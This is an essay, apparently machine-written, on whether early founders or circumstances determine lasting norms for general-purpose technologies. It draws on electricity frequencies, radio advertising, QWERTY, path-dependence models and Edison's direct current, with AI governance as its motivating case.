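# Individuals and Small Groups Who Set Lasting Norms for a General-Purpose Technology

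## What counts as a lasting norm, and how to tell who made it

Engineers at Westinghouse in Pittsburgh chose 60 cycles a second for their alternating current in 1891, according to Owen's *The origins of 60-Hz as a power frequency* (1997), and North America still uses that frequency. In 1922, a conference of 13 people recommended an absolute ban on direct radio advertising, according to the Radio Service Bulletin's *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (1922), but within a few years American stations were turning to advertisers for income.

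Both groups were small and acted while their technology was young. Why did one choice hold for more than a century while the other failed almost at once? Did either group change what happened, or would other people in their place have ended up with much the same result? These old questions about technology have become pressing for advanced AI, where a few companies and researchers have been setting rules since about 2017.

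A norm here is a rule or convention that people who build or use a technology expect one another to follow, whether or not it is law. Examples include a standard frequency for electricity supply and a professional taboo.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists use the term general-purpose technology for an invention that changes most of the economy, not only the industry it came from. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in a paper circulated in 1992 and published in 1995. They defined such a technology as one that spreads to most sectors, keeps improving long after its invention, and leads to further inventions in the fields that adopt it. Those inventions in turn make the original technology more worth improving.

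Electricity differs from the light bulb because it led to further inventions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), writing about generative AI, use the bulb as their example of an invention that raises productivity growth only while people are buying their first one. After that, output per hour stays at its new level and growth falls back. Electricity helped make the electronic computer possible, which in turn made the internet possible.

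Electricity and the internet are on the usual lists of general-purpose technologies, including the one in the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018). Biotechnology is also regularly listed, though partly for its potential. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, cite it as a field whose potential to become a general-purpose technology was clear early on. Radio and cryptography are usually missing, but they belong in the comparison because they developed so close to the others, radio out of electrical engineering and modern cryptography alongside the computer networks whose traffic it protects. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, treats cryptography as a general-purpose technology of a "strategic" kind, one that matters to both the economy and national security.

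The line between general-purpose technologies and others is too contested to rely on heavily. Bekar and colleagues report that some scholars recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, while others find a handful in every period. They themselves see the difference as a matter of degree. They also observe that a general-purpose technology usually starts out crude, with a narrow range of uses. The people who set its early norms are therefore setting them for a much more limited technology than the one that eventually spreads. The later breadth of computers and the internet came as a surprise.

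### Coordination, restraint and governance

Norms differ in what keeps people following them, and for durability this probably matters more than their subject.

A coordination norm is one that each party gains by following once the others follow it. In an invented example, two manufacturers of electrical equipment each earn 10 if they build for the same frequency, because their machines then work together, and 4 if they build for different ones. Once the first has chosen 60 cycles per second, the second loses 6 by choosing anything else. If the first had chosen 50, the second would have had just as good a reason to follow. Such a norm needs no enforcement, but a person or an accident has to determine which option everyone follows.

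Under a restraint norm, parties forgo something they would otherwise gain from. The advertising ban was a restraint norm. Suppose that two stations earn 6 each if neither carries advertising and 4 each if both do, because listeners tire of it, but that a station advertising alone earns 9 and leaves its rival with 2. Each station then earns more by advertising, whatever its rival does (9 against 6, or 4 against 2), so both advertise and both end up worse off than if neither had. An agreement between them won't hold unless something besides these earnings supports it, such as a law, a penalty, or a strong enough dislike of being the one who breaks it. If most people come to feel that dislike and expect others to feel it, the situation starts to resemble coordination, because each is content to hold back as long as the rest do.

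Real radio was less favourable to restraint than this example, because much of the benefit would have gone to listeners rather than to the stations. Weeks writes that station owners in the early 1920s faced rising costs for equipment, performers and music royalties, and that advertising was the only practicable way to cover them.

A governance norm settles who decides and on what grounds, but not what they decide. The 1922 conference also adopted one, resolving that radio was a public utility and that the federal government should regulate it "in the public interest". Such a norm can survive even when the decisions made under it change completely, so after a few decades it is hard to tell whether the same norm is still there.

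### Four tests

A norm counts as lasting here if most of those it applies to still follow it 20 years after its start and after its originators have lost control of it. The second condition is needed because a company that owns the patents on a standard can make its customers follow it for a long time, which shows only that the company's control has lasted. Scientists can similarly enforce a rule through their standing in a field. Leung, drawing on the history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, expects the power of AI researchers to decline over time. If that pattern is general, a norm that depends on its founders' prestige will not last indefinitely.

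The twenty-year threshold is arbitrary, and a norm can last longer than that and still be replaced. The Ganz company of Hungary settled on about 42 cycles a second in the early days of alternating current, and its customers, many of them in Italy, used that frequency for decades before 50 replaced it. No norm set since 2017 can meet the test before 2037, so for AI one can only look for the conditions that accompanied lasting norms in other technologies.

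A rule's wording can survive while people put the rule to a different use or give it a different meaning, which political scientists call conversion. This hardly arises with a number like 60, but it is always possible with a phrase like "the public interest", because two officials 40 years apart can apply the phrase to opposite ends, each in good faith. So to tell whether a norm has lasted, we have to check its meaning and use as well as its wording.

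Even the basic facts about who set a norm can be in dispute. Owen credits engineers at the German firm AEG in Berlin with choosing 50 cycles in 1891, whereas Neidhöfer (2011), in *50-Hz frequency*, finds that the Oerlikon Machine Company of Zurich was already using it in 1890. Knowing who came first also doesn't establish whether they mattered. That requires the counterfactual, meaning what would probably have happened if the person or group had not acted. Someone can set a norm without changing the outcome if everyone else was about to adopt the same rule anyway.

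The last test is whether the outcome could easily have been different. An outcome can pass this test even if no person or small group made it. If 30 power companies each bought whichever generator was cheapest that month, their purchases might tip a whole region towards 50 cycles or towards 60 without anyone intending it. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that a later outcome depends on early events that could easily have gone differently.

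Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, set a much stricter test in the 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* Garfinkel argues that people who care about the very long run need leverage, meaning they must find something that could go one way or the other and is then likely to stick, for foreseeable good or ill, far into the future. Garfinkel found it very hard to imagine what individuals early in the history of electricity could have done to have that sort of effect. The tests above cover decades, not centuries, and leave out whether the founders foresaw the result and whether it was good. A supply frequency can pass all of them but does little to answer Garfinkel's doubt, since it is not obvious that the world would be better or worse with the other frequency.

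### Evidence about what would have happened otherwise

Nobody can run 1891 again without Westinghouse. Historians have to make do with substitutes, and each of them can mislead.

The most common evidence that a norm could have been different is that there were rival proposals. If competent people at the time were pressing for something else, the result was at least not obvious to them. Neidhöfer quotes an engineer at the Swiss firm Brown Boveri who looked back over its early generators and found frequencies from 37 to 55 cycles, with a few outside that range. But many rival proposals can make an outcome look more open than it was. Lighting and transformers favoured high frequencies, while generators and motors favoured low ones, and by 1893–94 the engineer Emil Kolben was already recommending 50 to 60 for nearly all purposes. Some compromise in the middle was likely whoever chose it, though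 60 in particular was not. How much an individual mattered therefore depends on how specifically we describe the outcome, and claims about founders often shift from the specific description to the general one. For example, it may be true that Westinghouse's engineers gave America 60 cycles but not that they gave it a workable frequency.

Regions that chose differently come closer to an experiment. Japan began with American equipment that ran at 60 cycles per second, but in 1896 the Tokyo Electric Light Company installed German generators that ran at 50. The country still uses 50 northeast of Mount Fuji and 60 to the southwest. Physics is the same in both areas, so it cannot have determined the frequency. The Japanese case supports the claim that early purchases matter, which is weaker than the claim that a founder with a plan matters. Regions also copy each other, so they are rarely independent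 trials. General Electric built a Californian plant for 50 cycles in 1893–94, but the plant switched to 60 soon afterwards to match what the state already used.

If several people came up with the same thing independently, it would probably have appeared without any one of them. According to the Edison Tech Center's *AC Power History and Timeline*, Charles Bradley built a three-phase alternating-current generator in 1887, and Friedrich August Haselwander built one in Europe a couple of months later, by most accounts without knowing of Bradley's. Without one of them, three-phase power would still have arrived at almost the same time. Independent invention is strong evidence that a device was inevitable, but much weaker evidence that the conventions around it were. By Owen's dating, engineers in Pittsburgh and Berlin were working on the same technology in the same year and chose different frequencies.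 An argument that a norm was inevitable therefore needs evidence about the norm itself, as well as the technology.

Departures can also help show what sustains a norm. If a norm collapses soon after its champion dies or changes jobs, it probably depended on that person. If it survives, something else was sustaining it by then, perhaps the equipment and habits already built around it, or an organisation responsible for maintaining it. The founder may still have been essential at the start. A death or a routine transfer is better evidence than a resignation prompted by colleagues who have stopped listening, because in that case the norm was already failing before the founder left.

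### Why famous successes mislead

Most of the norm-setters who come to mind are remembered because their norms lasted. Few people outside the history of engineering have heard of Ganz's 42 cycles, an alternating-current frequency that did not become the standard. Suppose 100 small groups, all with energetic, far-sighted founders, each propose a convention for a new technology, and five of the conventions survive purely by luck. Anyone who studies only those five could wrongly credit the founders' qualities, because they would not see that the other 95 groups had founders just like them.

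The choice of technologies also adds bias, because a technology tends to be labelled general-purpose in hindsight. Bekar and colleagues point out that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but that no definite date marks the change. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right features but have so far not become efficient enough to spread. Anyone who wrote early rules for fuel cells will be left out of a study of general-purpose technologies, however good the rules were.

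The remedy is to compare successes with failures, ideally from the same technology and the same years. In an unusually close pair from radio, the same 13 people put a public-interest principle and an advertising ban into a single report, but only the principle went into American licensing law in 1927. Their talent and standing cannot explain why one proposal succeeded and the other failed.

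## The view that early individuals set lasting norms

On this view, the people who set a technology's first conventions have unusual influence because of their timing. While a technology is new, few people use it, so a convention is easy to adopt or change. Later users buy equipment and learn habits that fit whatever convention they find in place. A few engineers can therefore set a convention at the start that a government might fail to change 50 years later.

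The economic historian Paul David wrote in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that, close to the beginning, "essentially random, transient factors are most likely to exert great leverage". The philosopher William MacAskill told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast interview *Will MacAskill* that "you get moments of plasticity during the formation of a new institution". *The Effectiveness of Unreasonable Small Groups*, a page on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, goes further: "Much of the history of progress is just prosopography [collective biography] of small groups". The page is a list of remarkable groups, from Lwów mathematicians to competitive Tetris players, so it is a clear case of selecting remembered successes.

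David was writing about accidents. To get from his claim to MacAskill's, which is about founders, we have to assume that a person can deliberately provide the push that would otherwise come from chance.

### Why an early lead can grow

David's example was the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867 and spent six years rearranging its letters, largely to stop the type bars from jamming. Mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that took on the machine in 1873, finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and competitors soon had designs that didn't jam. The ten letters on the home row of one rival keyboard, the "Ideal", could spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without type bars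 began offering QWERTY as an option.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which teachers developed on Remington's QWERTY keyboard in the late 1880s. QWERTY typewriters became more valuable to employers as more typists learned the layout, and learning it became more valuable to typists as more offices bought QWERTY machines. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. Typists found it hard to unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could change theirs cheaply, so the manufacturers switched to QWERTY.

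Railways also fit this view. According to the economic history encyclopedia entry *path dependence*, new lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. The gauge that spread most widely is named after one engineer, Stephenson.

Critics dispute that QWERTY was ever the worse keyboard, but the argument that founders set lasting norms doesn't require it to be worse, because an early choice can last whether it was good or bad. David later argued in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a market to fail.

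The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out the mechanism more formally in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Everyone ends up on one side, and something as small as a dog in the road might decide which. He then modelled two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of buyer, one that prefers A and one that prefers B. The buyers arrive in random order, and the more earlier buyers have chosen a technology, the more each new buyer values it.

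Suppose, using invented numbers, that buyers who prefer B value A at 8 and B at 10, while buyers who prefer A do the reverse. Each option gains 0.5 in value for every earlier buyer who chose it. Until one option leads by five, buyers follow their own preferences, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if on the toss of a coin. Once A leads by five, its extra 2.5 outweighs the preference for B, and everyone chooses A from then on. B wins in the same way if it is the first to lead by five.

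In this model, a founder is someone who brings in the first few adopters. From a level start, technology A wins half the time. If its founder signs up three people before anyone else arrives, A wins 80 per cent of the time. With five, it always wins, even though the technology itself is no better. Arthur pointed out that the winner may be the worse technology, and that small subsidies will no longer dislodge it once it has won. He added that even an observer who knew every buyer's preferences couldn't have predicted which technology would win.

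### One extra ball in the urn

A Pólya urn makes the value of being early easy to calculate. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. At each step, one ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. Each ball represents an adopter, and each draw represents a newcomer who copies an earlier adopter at random.

Red's expected share stays at its starting value of 1/2. After the first draw, red has either 2/3 or 1/3 of the balls, with equal probability, and these average 1/2. Later draws don't change the expected share either.

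Now suppose a founder adds one red ball before the first draw, so two of the three balls are red. The first draw takes red's share to 3/4 with probability 2/3, or to 2/4 with probability 1/3. Red's expected share after that draw is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 2/4) = 2/3. The added ball has raised red's expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3. If the founder waits until the urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, adding one red ball raises it only to 51/101, or about 0.505, so the early ball has about 34 times the effect.

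The early ball raises red's chance of ending with more than half the balls from 1/2 to 3/4, so the founder's colour still ends in the minority one time in four. A red ball added when there are already 50 of each colour raises that chance only to about 0.54.

In this simple urn, red's final share can settle at any fraction, so the two colours usually continue to share the market. David relied on a generalised urn with stronger feedback. Arthur and two colleagues had proved that one colour's share in such an urn approaches 100 per cent. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of the number of balls of that colour. With two red balls and one blue, red then has a 4/5 chance of being drawn next, compared with 2/3 in the simple urn. Small leads grow until one colour has almost the whole market, but nobody can predict which colour it will be.

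### Where real technologies differ

Arthur assumed that nobody owns or strategically promotes either technology, and that buyers don't look ahead and can't delay their choice. Real companies compete hard for an early lead. Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, said "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas", according to Arthur's own web page, *W. Brian Arthur*. Buyers also look ahead. David thought that a system could win because people expected it to, and Arthur found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that rational expectations can make lock-in more likely. A founder who can convince others that a convention will win may therefore have more influence than the number of early users suggests.

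Other differences between the urn model and real adoption weaken the founder's influence. In the urn, every adopter adds one ball, but a government or a dominant company can add a thousand at once. Adding a thousand red balls when the urn is split 50–50 raises red's expected share to about 0.95, which far outweighs anything a founder did earlier. Balls also never leave the urn, whereas machines wear out and their owners can reconsider. Adapters make changing even easier. By the mid-1980s, the Apple IIc computer had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to a rival layout.

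The most serious limit is that increasing returns help coordination norms, but the feedback can run the other way for restraint norms. In the earlier example of two radio stations, a station gained 2 by advertising if its rival advertised, but 3 if its rival held back. The more widely stations observed a ban on advertising, the more a station could gain by breaking it. Arthur found that when returns diminish with adoption, early events average out and have no lasting effect. The keyboard and urn examples therefore give no reason to expect an early restraint to last, unless something else changes what people gain by breaking it.

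### Early plasticity, later rigidity

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill makes a broader claim that covers institutions and values as well as equipment. He compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but hardly at all once it sets, and calls the pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity". Eric Schliesser quotes both passages in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) and regards the claim as contentious. In 2025, MacAskill applied similar reasoning to advanced AI.

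One of MacAskill's examples is the US Constitution. Its authors wrote it in 116 days, and Americans amended it 11 times in the first six years but only once in the 50 years before the book appeared. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, a California Law Review article, also shows a decline over the Constitution's whole life, with fifteen amendments in the first third, seven in the second and five in the third.

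But the decline was far from steady. Ten of the first fifteen amendments were ratified together in 1791 as the Bill of Rights. Americans ratified none between 1804 and 1865. The end of the Civil War then made possible three in five years, including the one that abolished slavery. In MacAskill's metaphor, the Constitution was glass that had set until the war melted it again.

The federal Constitution may also be a poor guide to institutions in general. It has one of the lowest amendment rates in the world, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Constitution was made to be amended. So what's stopping us?* (2026), while American states have often revised and even replaced their own constitutions. The federal amendment procedure, which requires three-quarters of the states to agree, is a likelier cause than age alone, which should have made the states' constitutions hard to change too. That supports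 a narrower claim than MacAskill's, namely that the founders wrote the rule that determines how hard later change will be. For a technology, the equivalent would be the power to decide who may revise a standard and by what vote.

The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that long-lived entities will have stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlast everyone in them, yet their values often change greatly, and people keep changing software that could in principle run unaltered forever. Hanson also thinks MacAskill conflates two routes to lock-in, one in which a lasting power imposes its values on everyone else and another in which competition selects whichever values spread best. The difference matters for founders because a norm that wins by competition might have won from almost any starting point.

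In an earlier Crooked Timber post, *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), Schliesser objects that MacAskill explains the abolition of slavery through moral campaigners, with the Quakers as the model, and takes little interest in institutions, the violence that sometimes ended them, or the many cultures that did without slavery. These objections don't prove that the Quakers made no difference, but they do mean that the Quakers' campaign and its eventual success aren't enough to show how much difference they made.

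In the interview with Patel, MacAskill concedes that inventions depend far less on particular people than values do, and that it is hard to find a technology since the Industrial Revolution that wouldn't have appeared within decades anyway. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug perhaps saved tens of millions of lives, rather than the billion some credit him with, because others would soon have made similar advances. Technological norms lie somewhere between values and inventions, because a convention can stay open even when the invention was bound to come, as with the supply frequencies.

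### What happens when leaders and star scientists die

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken measured how much individuals matter by studying national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found 57 suitable cases between 1945 and 2000 and compared average economic growth in the five years before and after each death, excluding the year of the death.

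The variance of changes in growth was 31 per cent higher around these deaths than at other times in the same countries. If leaders made no difference, it should have been about the same. The probability of a result that strong by chance was about 6 per cent in one statistical test and under 2 per cent in the other. The average change was almost zero, as one would expect if some countries lost good leaders and others bad ones. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

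The effect came from autocracies. It was about 2.1 points among 29 autocrats and was especially clear for the nine who ruled without political parties. Jones and Olken detected no effect among 22 democratic leaders, though a sample that small could miss a modest one. They conclude that leaders matter where institutions are weak. This finding helps the case for founders more than the rest of their work does, because a new technology typically has few established bodies that could overrule the people building it. But this is only an analogy, since an engineer who proposes a standard can't command anyone to use it.

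The result gives less support to the claim that founders' influence lasts. Growth changed after the leaders died, so what they had been doing did not simply continue without them, as a lasting norm must. It is also much harder to credit a particular person than to show that people matter in general. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant.

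Science is closer to the setting in which technological norms form, because eminent researchers lead mainly by reputation. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. Using an algorithm that groups papers by subject, they identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

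After a star's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Most of the growth came from people who had done little work in the subfield before. Growth was strongest among the most cited papers, with the number in the top 1 per cent rising by about 38 per cent. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on different and more recent research.

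The stars had rarely kept others out by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge a dominant figure. The finding is good evidence that one person's standing can hold a field to a direction without formal power, which many people who set early norms also lack. However, they warn against applying the result to sciences organised differently from biomedicine, and a research direction is not a rule that anyone has agreed to follow.

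A star's influence can also continue after death. Newcomers entered a subfield less readily when the star's former collaborators held positions on funding panels or wrote many journal editorials, or when researchers in the subfield mostly worked with one another. These differences are suggestive, and several are too imprecise to rule out chance. If they are real, a founder's standing may protect a norm while the founder is alive, but after that the norm depends on who holds those positions next.

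## The view that circumstances decide and individuals are replaceable

On a rival view, founders matter little because physics, cost and demand leave only a few workable options, and many people are working on each. If one engineer had gone into another trade, someone else would soon have built much the same device, and buyers would have settled on much the same convention. The technology writer Kevin Kelly says in *Progression of the Inevitable* that if discoveries were inevitable, we would expect the people who make them to be "interchangeable, if not almost random".

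### Multiple discovery

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) lists similar cases, including the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959, and the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented independently in the 1930s.

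In the classic *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor. The legal scholar Mark Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writing that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. Lemley adds that the exceptions often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

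Robert Merton, also a sociologist, turned the pattern into a theory. In a 1961 paper quoted by the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so a discovery made only once is what needs explaining. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's findings were unknown when he died, and other scientists rediscovered them. Merton (1963) points out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that people had also been rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery itself for centuries.

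Merton still believed in scientific genius. He thought other scientists would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them. On his account, losing such a person would delay many discoveries but not prevent them. That delay can affect norms, because users may settle on a different convention in the meantime.

### What the lists leave out

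Ogburn and Thomas drew their cases from histories of science and technology and listed only inventions with at least two successful inventors, so their list doesn't show how many inventions had only one. Clancy writes in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that several people can have the same idea, because nobody compiled them from a full survey of ideas. Merton noted that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed, so we can't say how many people must work on it before a solution becomes likely. He warned that if funders supported only one or two of the people working on a problem, the discovery might be "anything but inevitable". Potter also counts some serious failed attempts, which are evidence that others were looking for a solution but not that they would have found one.

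Measured rates of independent discovery have been low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics that Clancy describes, 1.2 per cent said someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. A later study of structural biology, where researchers deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, found independent discovery for 2.9 per cent of proteins. For American patents the figure was nearer 0.02 per cent, judging by formal disputes over who had invented something first.

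Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. Important problems attract more people, and if the annual chance is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody finds the answer within 20 years falls to 12 per cent. These figures depend on the annual chance staying constant, which may well be wrong. Still, they fit Clancy's conclusion that the main trunk of scientific and technical knowledge is robust but "the positions of the branches and twigs are not".

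On this view, most norms are details that circumstances leave open, as they did the choice between rival supply frequencies. The rules on who may use an invention can differ just as much. British government cryptographers discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret, while American academics discovered it independently and published it several years later.

The lists hide such differences because they depend on a judgement about what counts as the same invention. Critics "pilloried" Ogburn and Thomas for imprecision on this point, according to INSEAD Knowledge. A broad label like "the telephone" produces more multiples than a narrow one because it leaves out the details that norms govern.

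### Three degrees of path dependence

The other part of the case against founders is that, after the invention, people have a reason to replace an early convention if it is a bad one, even though increasing returns may let it spread. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees and illustrated them with home video recorders.

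If the VHS and Betamax formats had been equally good and VHS had won by chance, the early choice would have had a lasting effect but done no harm. This is first-degree path dependence. If Betamax had turned out to be better, but nobody could have known it when buyers were choosing, the result would have been regrettable and expensive to change, but not a mistake given what people knew. This is second-degree path dependence. Path dependence is third-degree only if people ended up with the worse outcome even though a better one was feasible and they knew, or could have found out, that it was worth its cost.

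Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the third degree conflicts with the standard economic view that markets reach efficient outcomes. First- and second-degree cases are common, since any durable machine ties its owner to a past decision. They expect third-degree cases to be rare because someone can make money by correcting an avoidable error.

One of Arthur's own examples illustrates their point. Technology A is worth 10 to each of its first ten adopters, 11 to each of the next ten, and so on. Technology B starts at 4 but rises by 3 with every ten adopters. Buyers who consider only what they would get today all choose A, although 100 adopters together would gain 1,750 from B and only 1,450 from A. But a company that owned B could pay the first ten buyers 6 each and the next ten 3 each, or 90 in all. B would then be worth 10 to the next buyer, the same as A with no adopters, and the company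 could recover its money from later buyers, who would gain far more.

This remedy needs an owner who knows that B is better and can profit from its adoption. Nobody owns a professional taboo the way a company owns a patent or a video format, so for many norms no one would profit from steering everyone to the better rule.

Liebowitz and Margolis mainly targeted the QWERTY example. David had repeated a claim that typists who retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard, introduced in the 1930s, recovered the cost within ten days. According to the encyclopedia entry *path dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the experiments behind such claims and found them dubious. They cited other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, and concluded that retraining would never pay. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts the advantage higher, at about 10 per cent. Even so, according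 to the entry, switching would probably cost more than it gained, so staying with QWERTY is not a remediable error.

Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism was weaker against David's account of how touch-typing lessons helped QWERTY win in the first place. They replied that makers of other keyboards could have offered their own training, but they gave no evidence that any did.

Their argument was stronger for video recorders. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. It had chosen a cassette the size of a paperback, which at first held only an hour of recording, too little for a whole film or football game. The VHS cassette was larger and could hold more tape, and the version that RCA began selling in 1977 recorded for four hours. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. Imitation helped, as distributors increasingly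 backed VHS because they saw others doing so, but Sony's head start also failed to make up for Betamax's short recording time.

### Contingent without being inefficient

Defenders of path dependence replied that Liebowitz and Margolis were answering a different question. Market failure matters to a government deciding whether to intervene, but a founder can matter even if the result is harmless, so first-degree path dependence is enough.

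Railway gauge is the clearest example. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway to a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he had worked with it on coal tramways near Newcastle. The line opened in 1830 and became a model for others. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. According to *path dependence*, the world's railways would have developed differently if they had won, or if Stephenson had learned his trade on almost any other tramway. Many engineers today would prefer a broader gauge, but not by enough to justify rebuilding the tracks, so there is no error to remedy. Stephenson's early career still determines the gauge of more than half the world's railways.

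People also don't always correct expensive mistakes. British railways used small, antiquated coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. One estimate is that modern wagons and matching track facilities would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and returned about 24 per cent a year to society on the investment. But the collieries owned many of the wagons and had legal rights to compensation, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Change came only after the government nationalised both industries. Even this may not count as a third-degree case, because nobody has worked out whether changing the ownership rules earlier would have been worth the trouble.

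Cost still limits what founders can do. Stephenson's railway gauge was slightly narrower than ideal, and a disadvantage that small can last for centuries. Edison's direct current had a much larger disadvantage for distributing power, and alternating current largely replaced it.

### Edison's direct current

Thomas Edison had almost everything a person needs to set lasting norms, according to the founders' view. In 1882 he opened the Pearl Street power station in New York, which supplied direct current (current that always flows the same way) at 110 volts. He chose that voltage because higher ones made his lamps flicker and shocks more dangerous. By October 1887 there were about 121 Edison central stations, according to one estimate in Millard's *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* (1992). Edison was also the most famous inventor in the world.

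He had trouble sending power over long distances. The power a wire carries is the voltage times the current, but the power it wastes as heat is the square of the current times the wire's resistance. If a station delivers 11,000 watts at 110 volts through a wire with a resistance of 0.1 ohms, the current is 100 amperes and the wire wastes 100² × 0.1 = 1,000 watts. At 1,100 volts, the same power needs only 10 amperes, so the wire wastes 10² × 0.1 = 10 watts, a hundredth as much. The company could instead accept the original loss and use a wire with a hundredth of the copper.

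Edison could not take advantage of this, because he had no practical way to raise direct current to a high voltage for transmission and lower it again for the lamps. At 110 volts, the need for thick copper cables made it uneconomic to send power more than about a mile. Edison's three-wire system extended the range to at most about six miles. The price of copper also doubled between 1886 and 1888, after a French syndicate cornered the market.

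Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, solved the problem. A transformer has two coils of wire around an iron core. A changing current in one coil produces a changing magnetic field, which drives a current in the other, and the ratio of turns in the two coils sets the new voltage. Direct current produces a steady field, so transformers don't work with it. European firms were already selling transformers in the 1880s, and George Westinghouse's company installed its first alternating-current lighting system in Buffalo in 1886. Alternating-current motors soon followed, and their inventors were replaceable too, since Nikola Tesla and the Italian physicist Galileo Ferraris invented them independently at about the same time.

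Edison fought against alternating current. His laboratory electrocuted dogs, calves and horses with it to demonstrate its dangers, and he told the financier Henry Villard that it was "not worth the attention of practical men". The fear of shocks had some effect. Millard writes that safety regulation slowed the spread of alternating current in North America and stopped it for a time in Britain. But in 1892 Edison's company merged with a competitor to form General Electric, which soon began making alternating-current equipment, and Edison left the industry. Niagara Falls, the most prominent power project of the time, also adopted alternating current. The Roots of Progress' *Why AC won the Electricity Wars* concludes that physics and economics had doomed direct current from the start.

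Direct current was "doomed" only given the equipment of the time. A General Electric engineer told GE Reports that Edison lost because the technology to raise direct-current voltage didn't exist. It does now, and power companies use high-voltage direct current for some long cables. So the circumstances that defeated Edison included a missing invention as well as the laws of physics.

### The rotary converter

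Direct current also stayed in use long after its supposedly decisive battle with alternating current. Direct-current motors started with more force than early alternating-current motors and were easier to control, so they ran trams, lifts and many factory machines better. Even the largest customers at Niagara converted the alternating current they bought into direct current.

Many of them could do so because of the rotary converter, a spinning machine that turns alternating current into direct current. A city could buy cheap power from a distant alternating-current station and feed it into its existing direct-current network without replacing customers' motors or lamps, and the old central stations became substations. Millard finds that mixed systems of this kind were the dominant form of electricity supply by the early twentieth century.

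Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn, in *The Economics of Gateway Technologies and Network Evolution* (1988), call a device like the rotary converter a gateway, because it lets two otherwise incompatible systems work together. They argue that the converter did much to end the contest between direct and alternating current. A direct-current company could use it to join the larger network at once and replace its own equipment as it wore out, instead of having to choose between scrapping its network and staying outside the larger one.

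That makes Edison's defeat weaker evidence against lock-in than it first appears. The converter let much of Edison's installed equipment stay in use, so alternating current didn't have to overcome the full cost of replacing it. If the converter had arrived 20 years later, direct current might have held the city centres more firmly, though it would still have been expensive to transmit over long distances. New York's last five direct-current customers kept their service until 2007, when the utility that bears Edison's name decided to disconnect them, according to *Tesla's Last Triumph* in The American Spectator.

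Edison's choice of voltage has outlasted his direct-current system. American homes now receive alternating current at a nominal 120 volts, close to the 110 he picked for his lamps, while European homes receive roughly twice that. Transformers can supply either voltage, so transmission costs gave nobody a strong reason to change the American voltage once people had bought lamps and appliances for it.

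## The view that early norms fade or change meaning unless an organisation maintains them

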